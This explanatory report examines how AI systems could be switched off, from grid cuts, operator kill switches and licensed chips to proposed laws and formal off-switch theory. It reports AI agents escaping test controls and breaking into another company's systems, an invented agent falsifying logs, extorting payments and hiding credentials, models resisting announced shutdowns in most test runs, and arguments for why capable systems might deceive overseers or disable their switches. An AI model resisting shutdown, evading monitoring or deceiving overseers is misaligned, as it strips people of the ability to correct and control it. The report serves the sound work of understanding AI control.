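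This equipment is less dependable than it sounds. The chips in a training run all start and stop work together, so a site's power demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Malik reports in *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* that these swings are wearing out batteries and generators early, and that gas turbines have cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Some backups might therefore fail when someone cuts the grid supply, but nobody planning a shutdown could rely on that.

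The last layer of protection is other data centres. Large online services keep copies of their software, including the model, at several sites. If one site stops responding, the network sends its users' requests to the others, often within seconds, and users may notice only a slower service. Stopping the service therefore means stopping every site. A training run is easier to interrupt because it needs all its chips at once, but it saves its progress regularly, so the developer can resume from the last save.

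### What an operator can switch off

Data centre operators can act much faster than the utility. From a console, they can cancel an agent's passwords, stop the program that runs the model or turn off the servers within seconds or minutes. Many data halls also have an emergency power-off button for fires or electrocutions. It cuts power from the backup batteries as well as the grid, but each button covers only one room or building.

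Companies have started to sell more precise controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce. It lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its task. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of accounts the operator manages, but the product can't cancel a password the agent has stolen from somebody else.

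Most of the delay in cutting power comes from deciding to do it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the controls on a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then changed its emergency procedure. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

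An operator who is watching and willing to act can therefore stop a system in minutes. Governments need their own powers for cases where the operator doesn't know what is happening, refuses to act or has lost control of the machines.

### Brown University's six steps

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, is the most detailed study of these cases. It examines how US authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped the control of the company using it, and arranges the possible responses in six steps. Cutting the grid supply comes last because it is the most costly and least precise.

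| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud company | It holds passwords or accounts that no person knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
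| 4. Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to cut it off | Internet carriers and exchanges, owners of shared data centres | Officials must reach many firms, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

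Some evidence suggests that the first two steps could fail. Colgan and colleagues see signs that agents in tests may be able to get round monitoring, and agents have already acquired and used credentials that their operators didn't know about.

Several steps could also fail at once. The developer may be unable to act, unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or relying on compromised monitoring. People may also disagree about whether the system is out of control. These failures would be unlikely to coincide by chance, but a capable system could cause all of them by deceiving or threatening the people in charge and feeding them false data, so the six steps are not independent chances to stop it.

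Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, fine-tunes it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments, which it presents as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. The firm sees only falsified logs. The model's original developer can't step in because its licence gives it no control over the customised agent or the hardware.

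They deliberately chose a case of moderate danger. They expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. That makes their findings less alarming, since a president who was convinced that a takeover had begun would be unlikely to wait for a judge. But an active takeover would probably pass through a stage like the one in their example, when a shutdown would do the most good but the evidence is still disputed and officials still care whether they are breaking the law.

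### When the grid connection fails

Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, has had two such events.

The larger one began shortly before 8 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a fault took a high-voltage line out of service. Demand fell by more than 3 GW on the PJM grid, which serves 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) put this at about 3% of the grid's total demand. Nieboer gives a later figure of about 3.8 GW, the largest transfer of its kind that PJM has experienced. The data centres' own control systems had briefly moved them to backup power, according to a statement by the utility, Dominion Energy, in The Energy News Beat's *Data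 Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*. Dominion hadn't disconnected anyone.

Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, compares this with a 2024 event in which about 1,500 MW left the grid. NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, investigated that event. Such transfers are fairly common on a smaller scale. Nieboer cites a count of 26 large ones at computing sites between 2023 and 2025.

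Several gigawatts of data centres lost their grid supply within seconds, but the equipment inside kept the power on, as designed. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop an AI system from a utility's control room. A mass disconnection would also affect everybody else on the grid. After the July event, the grid took about ten minutes to settle, and people in northern Virginia reported flickering lights and strange noises from their refrigerators. There was no widespread blackout, so the grid could probably absorb the sudden loss of one large site. Cutting off a whole region's data centres would be riskier, and operators would want to do it in stages.

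A small site has little effect on the grid, but it may share a power line with its neighbours or a building with other companies. In the white paper's example, cutting the power to the shared data centre would also stop the computers of tenants who had nothing to do with the agent.

### What US law allows

Utilities can physically disconnect a customer very quickly, since they operate large switches remotely every day. The obstacle is mainly legal. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow that it had to stop an AI system by cutting its power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". If the companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, and Colgan and colleagues call disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best.

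Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the people who wrote the power grid's rules never considered that an industrial site might need to be disconnected suddenly because its computers were harming people thousands of miles away. A judge might eventually order the disconnection, but the AI agent could have copied itself elsewhere by then.

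The federal government can already reduce data centres' use of the grid in a different kind of emergency. During a heatwave in early July 2026, the Department of Energy issued orders that allowed temporary cuts to large customers' grid power, as The Energy News Beat's *Largest US power grid PJM escalates emergency actions to avoid blackouts* (2026) reports. The orders show that officials can act within days or hours when the law allows it. But they covered sites of at least 50 MW that had backup generation, and were meant to free up electricity for others. A data centre could obey such an order and keep computing on its backup generators.

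The white paper says in a footnote that it considers only agents that can't quickly set themselves up again elsewhere, and that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. Cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer judged that once copies had spread around the world, existing technical tools such as shutting down the internet were unlikely to be reliable.

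### The suspension of Mythos and Fable

In 2026, the US government got two AI models switched off without cutting the electricity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

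ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) is timestamped 12:12 a.m. the next day, so the shutdown took less than seven hours, presumably including hours spent reading the order and talking to lawyers. Fortune (2026) also places the shutdown late on Friday.

The government relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a jailbreak that let users bypass Fable's limits on hacking. It called the response disproportionate but complied. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known US use of export controls of this kind, and Anthropic's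 other models stayed available. On 1 July, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and the models were available again.

The episode is good evidence that a government can halt even a commercial service available to hundreds of millions of people within hours, when the developer cooperates and controls the computers. It also shows that a company can withdraw its most advanced product for nearly three weeks and then restore it, which many people assume commercial pressure would make impossible.

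This was a very easy test of an off-switch for a rogue AI, though, because the models weren't resisting and everyone knew where they were. The order also restricted who could use the models rather than whether they could run. Anthropic kept the weights, which is why it could bring the models back so soon. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the same order would have achieved little, because the developer didn't control the hardware the agent was running on.

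### Proposed shutdown powers

The US bill known as the AI Kill Switch Act would give the government a more direct power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted what its agents had done. As the BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) describes it, the bill has these main provisions:

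- The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down an AI model or tool.
- Developers would have to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, which no US law currently requires.
- Companies would have to report incidents and failures to the government.
- An official framework would set out graduated responses, from slowing a system down to stopping it completely.

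Lieu cited the suspension of Mythos and Fable as a reason for the bill, because the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to address a safety concern. The bill would provide clear authority instead. In late October, Colgan and colleagues found that officials still had no fast, lawful way to cut a system's power, and described the measures under discussion as proposals.

In May 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a government minister shut down AI systems, or the data centres that host them, if they posed a catastrophic risk to people's lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported it but the government had not endorsed it. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and hold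 regular emergency exercises. After an incident, they could restart only once they had taken steps to reduce the risk and begun monitoring for further incidents.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. The criticism applies more to the US bill than to the British amendment, because the bill places its technical duties on developers, who may not control the machines, while the amendment covers the people who can press the emergency button. Exercises would matter too, since data centre operators who have never practised a shutdown may find during a real one that they don't know which servers belong to whom.

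The British amendment would require the government to give data centres as much notice as possible, so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court. This reasonably protects a business facing a mistaken order, but if the AI system can read the operator's email, the notice also warns the system. A law could instead permit an immediate shutdown lasting a few days, with court review afterwards and compensation if the government was wrong.

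Some supporters of these measures have in mind a set of procedures rather than a literal switch. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, the group that backed the British amendment, describes procedures for quickly stopping both the development and the use of advanced systems.

### Could attackers use the switch?

Any mechanism that can turn off important AI systems is useful to an attacker. A hostile government could use it in wartime to disable the systems that defend computer networks, and a criminal could threaten to use it unless paid. A rogue AI could use it to shut down AI systems that were helping people resist. The Washington Examiner's op-ed against the US bill, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), states the most extreme form of this objection in its headline. The article opens with a scenario in which an AI has changed the passwords on its own servers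 and locked out its controllers. A switch that depended on those passwords would also be useless in that scenario.

The danger of a false shutdown is greatest with a single remote command that could stop many systems at once. A false shutdown would also do more damage as hospitals, banks and power companies came to depend on AI.

But a shutdown law doesn't need such a command. Officials could send an order to each data centre, where staff would confirm it through a separate channel and then cut the power by hand. An attacker's false order would stop only the sites where it fooled the staff. This process would be slower than a remote command, perhaps by several minutes or more, but still much faster than going to court. Companies already have remote shutdown controls, so rejecting the bill wouldn't remove that target. The objection therefore counts strongly against centralising the switch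 but only weakly against having one at all.

### Chips that need a licence

All these methods require someone to find the right machines and act. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed AI chips that would stop by themselves. According to Axios, such a chip would work only with a valid operating licence.

A scheme of this kind could work as follows:

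1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and builds in a public key, a number that the chip can use to check the regulator's digital signature.
2. The regulator signs a licence that allows one particular chip to perform a certain number of operations.
3. The chip verifies the signature and counts its operations.
4. When it reaches the limit, it stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

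The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can deliver the licence as a small file. The regulator shuts down a system by not renewing its licences. It doesn't need to know where the chips are, and they would stop working even if the operator had generators or refused to cooperate. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the agent would stop when the licences ran out, even though the developer had no access to the hardware and the firm's logs were false.

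The length of the licence determines how long this takes. If licences last a week and the emergency starts at a random moment, the chips run for another three and a half days on average. Daily licences would reduce the average to 12 hours, but a fault at the regulator could then halt most of the world's AI within a day. If licences count operations, a system could also make them last longer by running slowly. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a day's allowance would be about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would last ten days at a tenth of that speed. A clock inside the chip would prevent this if nobody could tamper with it.

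CNAS says that versions of the technology already exist but that manufacturers would have to strengthen them against sophisticated attackers. It also says that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips contained the mechanism. The millions of AI chips already in use would be exempt unless their owners could add something similar through a software update, which would be easier to remove. Most of these older chips would gradually go out of use, because AI chips usually last only a few years. A licensing rule could therefore be effective in the 2030s, but it offers much less protection against systems running now.

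Licensing would not solve the problem of recognising the danger either, because the regulator would keep renewing the licences of a system that concealed what it was doing.

### Limits that intelligence can't get round

Licensed chips are an example of the safeguards Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommended in 2025, which rest on physical and mathematical limits. Russell warns that a superintelligence will have thought of every countermeasure. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that some obstacles don't get smaller when the attacker is cleverer, because getting past them takes a certain amount of time, computation or energy.

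A digital signature shows how strong such an obstacle can be. Suppose forging one means guessing a 128-bit secret key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If each guess overwrites 128 bits, Landauer's limit implies that trying them all would take at least 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly the electricity the world generates in a year. Using H100s, with a thousand operations per guess, would take about 5 billion times as much energy. A longer key makes forgery even harder and requires very little extra computation from the defender.

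The calculation assumes that an attacker can only guess. A mathematician, human or artificial, might find a flaw in the signature method, and large quantum computers would break several common methods. Engineers could also make mistakes when they build the chip. Above all, the attacker could steal the key or persuade an official to sign a licence.

The same reasoning supports using simple mechanical switches rather than sophisticated software. If a person has to pull a lever to disconnect the batteries, and the lever has no connection to a network, an AI system can't hold it in place by changing a password. The system would have to stop the person from reaching the lever or convince them not to pull it. Having several people at different sites, each able to cut the power without the others' permission, would make both much harder, but would also lead to more accidental shutdowns.

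## Would a capable system have reason to resist being switched off?

Whether an AI system can block its off switch matters only if the system might try. In this debate, a system has a reason to do something if doing it would help achieve the system's goals, whether or not the system feels anything. A system can therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown without fearing it, although many people doubt that one would resist, since evolution didn't shape machines and they have no fear of death.

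### The argument from goals

Stuart Russell's best-known example is a robot with the single goal of fetching coffee. The robot places no value on its own existence, but it can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way, so preventing that would help it succeed. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that staying on is useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would share this reason to avoid shutdown.

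The argument has four premises:

1. The system chooses the actions that it expects to achieve its goals best.
2. It would achieve those goals better if it kept running.
3. It knows that people could switch it off, and it has some means of preventing them.
4. None of its goals gives it a stronger reason to let them.

Many systems lack the knowledge and the means to resist being switched off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them. It wouldn't resist, whatever its goals. An agent with a command line and an email account may have both the knowledge and the means.

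Others reply that a machine has no reason to resist unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2015 interview with Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, for this view. But none of the four premises requires a drive to survive, and the coffee robot doesn't have one. To refute the argument, LeCun and those who agree with him would have to reject premise 1, perhaps because language models don't pursue goals consistently, or premise 4, by showing that developers can give a system a stronger goal of obeying people.

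Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues against premise 4. A system may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and staying on might help with one of them while damaging the rest. Thorstad adds that a takeover argument needs a stronger claim, that systems would resist shutdown even when staying on would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would ruin most goals that involve human welfare. He accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some tests, but considers this weak evidence for the stronger claim.

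Some researchers have tried to show, by counting possible goals, that a system is likely to resist shutdown. Thorstad reports that Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training determines a system's behaviour only in situations it has met, and that every goal consistent with its training is equally likely. Suppose one such goal makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation. We can swap the value it gives to being off with the value it gives to some state that the system can keep returning to. The result is an equally likely goal that makes shutdown a bad choice for a system that cares enough about the future. If there are many such states, most of the possible goals favour staying on.

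Thorstad replies that training doesn't work this way, because models carry over what they learn to similar cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues. It argues that we can learn little about how the actual system will behave from how it would behave under most rearrangements of its values.

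These criticisms show that the argument from goals doesn't prove resistance is likely, but not that people can count on obedience. For that, somebody has to build a system for which premise 4 is false and verify that it is. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain why penalising bad behaviour may not be enough. A system that expects its programmers to change its goals has a reason to mislead them, and a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues would rather build a system that has no reason to mislead its programmers.

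### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a system would have a positive reason to leave its switch alone. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering some action and has three options:

- **Act** at once, bypassing the off-switch.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
- **Defer**, by proposing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

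Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Deferring to a person who always allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does better by deferring, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

But people make mistakes. If the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, they allow a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*, which is less than the value of acting at once, 2, when *e* exceeds 0.4.

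| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring stops paying when the person errs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% of the time |
| 80% | 6 | 8 − 10*e* | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 1% |

With equal stakes on both sides, the robot has a reason to defer only if the person would make fewer mistakes than the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off-switch, because the car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

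They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

incentive to defer = σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value and σ² measures its uncertainty. The person's sensitivity, *s*, is how much more likely they are to allow the action as its true value rises, and *c* is the chance that they will overrule the robot's best guess. If the robot is certain, σ² is zero and it gains nothing by deferring. The same is true if the person presses the switch at random, because *s* is then zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes, under several models of imperfect human judgement, that the robot will disable its switch unless it is uncertain.

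### What happens as systems become more capable

A more capable system would probably predict people's wishes better and become more confident in its predictions. But people may not make fewer errors, and they may make more as the system proposes actions that are harder to check. If people err 3% of the time, a system that is 60% confident that they would want an action should defer to them, but one that is 99% confident should not. The system can therefore lose its incentive to respect the off switch as it becomes more powerful.

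This may be harmless if the system's confidence is justified. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a result by Milli and colleagues that a robot with a good understanding of people's preferences can serve them better by sometimes disobeying them. The danger comes from a system that is confident and wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine one programmed to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubts about the goal itself, which is what the programmers got wrong.

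The size of the possible harm matters too. If a bad action did 100 units of harm instead of 10, the robot with 95% confidence would do better to defer as long as the person erred less than about 34% of the time, instead of 5%. Developers could therefore encourage deference by making a system treat irreversible harm as extremely bad. That would help only if the system could recognise which actions might cause such harm.

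Making a system less confident than the evidence warrants would also encourage it to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the system less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that in their model, the person's decision is the only source of information about what the person wants. If there are other sources, a system might do better to disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

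Another problem arises when the person and the system know different things. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The assistant knows which version of the operating system its code will work on, but only the person knows which version the computer has. If the assistant always waits for approval, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code will work. It can then be best for the assistant to sometimes act without asking, even though both want the same result and the person is perfectly rational.

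### Neth's objections

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the original result depends on assumptions that real systems may not meet, including that the robot always values more information. Deferring is attractive partly because the person's answer reveals something about their preferences, and a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good implies that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. But the theorem applies only to decision-makers who maximise expected value and are certain that they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

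Following those rules exactly takes an impractical amount of computation, and a sensible system would allow for its own errors anyway. Neth shows that such a system sometimes has a reason to refuse free information. A system designed to be especially cautious about the worst case can also have a reason to refuse it, because it gives extra weight to the risk that the information is misleading.

Neth's other objection is that people's answers may not reflect their preferences, since people lie, misunderstand questions and deceive themselves. He imagines an assistant, Rob, that can book a hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she would accept 90% of the time and those bookings would be worth 45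 on average. If her answer is wrong with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so Rob should book without asking once *e* exceeds about 1.2%. This threshold is much lower than the 10% chance that booking without asking would be a mistake, because a bad booking would lose Alice only 5 on average, while a mistaken refusal would lose her 45.

If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then choose freely, listening would never hurt, but Rob might book even if Alice objected. An off-switch has to stop the system, not just tell it what someone thinks.

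Neth argues that even if systems deferred in nearly all cases, a single failure to defer could be irreversible, and that misleading answers are too common for anyone to assume such failures are rare. He also sees a deeper problem with the off-switch game, which was meant to spare developers from having to specify human preferences correctly. Whether Rob defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, and specifying those beliefs correctly may be just as hard.

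### Making a system indifferent to shutdown

Developers could instead try to make the system indifferent to whether people switch it off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. Unless the system is indifferent to being destroyed, it has a reason to take control of the detonator or the person.

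Suppose a cleaning robot expects to earn 100 points if it keeps running. If shutdown earns it only 20 points, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the switch. If shutdown earns it 200, it has a reason to get people to press the switch, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general when the reward for shutdown is too low or too high. At exactly 100 points, the robot gains nothing by influencing whether people press the switch, so the designers need a shutdown reward that always matches what the robot expects to earn by continuing.

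Indifference also matters during learning, because a robot that people often interrupt in one room might learn to avoid that room. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied how to prevent this. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, they showed that some learning methods can still learn the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, provided there are limits on how often people interrupt.

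The flaw in this approach is that an indifferent system has no reason to keep the switch working. If the switch's cable ran across the floor and the cleaning robot could finish a second sooner by cutting it, even that tiny gain would be reason enough, because the robot loses nothing when the switch stops working. It could also build a second robot without a switch if that were slightly cheaper. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch as a research aim, and Soares and colleagues require a corrigible system to repair a broken safety measure or at least report it. Designers could add a penalty for cutting the cable, but they would also have to anticipate everything else the switch depends on.

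### Thornley's theorems

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, defines the shutdown problem as designing a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about systems that meet some apparently harmless conditions. For example, a system that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Roughly, the theorems imply the following:

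1. **Preference leads to interference.** If a system prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, it will try to prevent the pressing. If it prefers the other outcome, it will try to cause the pressing.
2. **Useful systems usually have a preference.** Consider a system that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. It could run for a short or a long time and discover from 0 to 5 facts in either case, which gives 36 ways of pairing a short run with a long one. It can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3, for instance, it must prefer a long run with 4 facts to the short run with 3.
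3. **Patient systems will pay to interfere.** A useful system should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. If it regards a day without discoveries as no better than being off, it will also give up today's 50 facts to avoid being shut down before it can find the 101.

The theorem about preferences assumes that the system cares whether it has interfered with the button only because of the effects. Thorstad thinks the argument fails here, and compares the system to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. A shutdown request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and a system that cares about people's wishes would see ignoring the request as a drawback.

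Thornley considered training systems to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but he argues that developers couldn't be sure what such training had achieved. A system might learn not to block the button physically but still hide its behaviour, make threats or build a decoy button. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad replies that a system can be less than perfectly obedient without being so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He is probably right that the theorems don't establish such extreme indifference. But Thornley's point about verification still stands, because developers who can't tell whether a system dislikes interference in general or only specific kinds of it can't rely on that dislike in a new situation.

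### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's own proposal rejects a different condition, that a system must either prefer one of two outcomes or be exactly indifferent between them. People's preferences often don't meet this condition, and decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. For example, someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician usually still can't decide if the law firm offers another $100 a year. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra $100 would lead them to choose law.

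A system could have incomplete preferences about how long it runs. It would prefer a long run that yields 4 facts to a long run that yields 3, but would have no preference between any long run and any short one. It would then have no reason to give anything up for a longer run, but could still work hard for as long as it ran.

Thorstad describes an attempt by Cullen and colleagues (2026) to train such systems in simple games, where an agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. Their method reduces the reward when the agent keeps choosing games of the same length. They measure the agent's neutrality, which is highest when it chooses every available length equally often, and its usefulness, which compares the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the length it chose. The trained agents came close to the maximum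 on both.

Thorstad mainly objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a large loss. Suppose a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and the longer game offers more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button every time, but the neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do so even if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. The loss could matter a great deal in practice. Charging a robot's battery, for example, is useful mainly because it lets the robot run longer.

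The method also doesn't fix the main flaw of indifference. A system with no preference about how long it runs has no obvious reason to repair its shutdown button, and Thornley's definition of the problem doesn't require it to.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines gaps in preferences with uncertainty and a strict ranking of goals. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of a lower-ranked good can make up for the loss of a higher-ranked one. If obeying a shutdown instruction ranks highest, no number of facts or coins can outweigh it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that this works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope when the system stops. An AI balancing a power grid, for instance, would need something to take over.

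### A system that aims to be switched off

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a more unusual proposal in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026). He suggests making shutdown the system's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. A system too weak to reach its off-switch would do the work, while one capable enough to be dangerous would be able to reach the switch and would shut itself down.

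The system would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that the system can use any dangerous ability to escape it, and a simple off-switch is just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as the developers can make it. If they are worried about the system gaining unrestricted internet access, for example, they can set up a web page that shuts it down the first time it visits. If they are worried about manipulation, they can provide puzzles about human psychology that are easier than manipulating somebody, and solving them opens the inner sandbox.

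This works like one of Bostrom's tripwires, except that the system has a reason to set it off. A system would normally gain by hiding a dangerous ability, whereas this one would gain by using it immediately. Conitzer shows that developers would never create a dangerous system if four assumptions held:

- Every dangerous ability has a weaker form that is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system with the weaker form before they build one with the dangerous form.
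- The tested system does escape and press the switch at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and doubts each of them. Developers might overlook a dangerous ability, or capabilities might jump too far between one system and the next. Training might also produce a system that doesn't pursue shutdown as intended. A language model that has learned to complete every task it receives might finish its secondary task before shutting down, making large changes to the world in the process. Developers who wanted the work done might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox, which would defeat its purpose. *The Law of Stop* observes that no engineer can guarantee that developers will refrain from this.

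The system might also harm or threaten people to make them switch it off. Soares and colleagues raised this concern about any system that gains from shutdown. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, who had made a similar proposal in *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), argue that the problem is not so serious. Conitzer's easily reached switch is meant to reduce the danger, since a system able to threaten people effectively should already have been able to escape. But this again depends on whether the developers correctly judged which abilities are easier than others.

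A last difficulty is that people might come to depend on a system before it manages to shut itself down. To avoid this, Conitzer recommends puzzles that a system will either solve quickly or never solve. He presents the idea as an addition to other safety methods, which is reasonable because it could stop some dangerous systems even if it missed others.

### A working switch and a willing system

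Even a system that never resisted shutdown would need a physical switch, because a broken connection might keep the shutdown command from reaching it, or a criminal who had stolen its weights might retrain it to ignore the command. Somebody would then have to cut the power or withhold the chips' licences.

Even with a reliable physical switch, the system still needs to be willing to be shut down. If it has a reason to avoid shutdown, it can act long before anyone tries to switch it off, by hiding its mistakes, making itself hard to replace or persuading the staff that nothing is wrong.

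Developers therefore have to establish separately that the switch works and that the system would let them use it. Repeatedly cutting the power to a cooperative system tests the switch, but it doesn't show whether a more capable system would allow it. The suspension of Mythos and Fable, for example, tested only the switch.

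## What do today's models do when a shutdown is coming?

Researchers have tested this by giving models a task and then announcing a shutdown. The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, a US nonprofit. They published a first version in 2025 and a journal version in 2026. According to Thorstad, they asked thirteen models to solve maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, each model received a notice that running the command again would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

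The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. These rates are less alarming than they sound, because the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and hadn't told them to allow a shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even at the expense of its task brought its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

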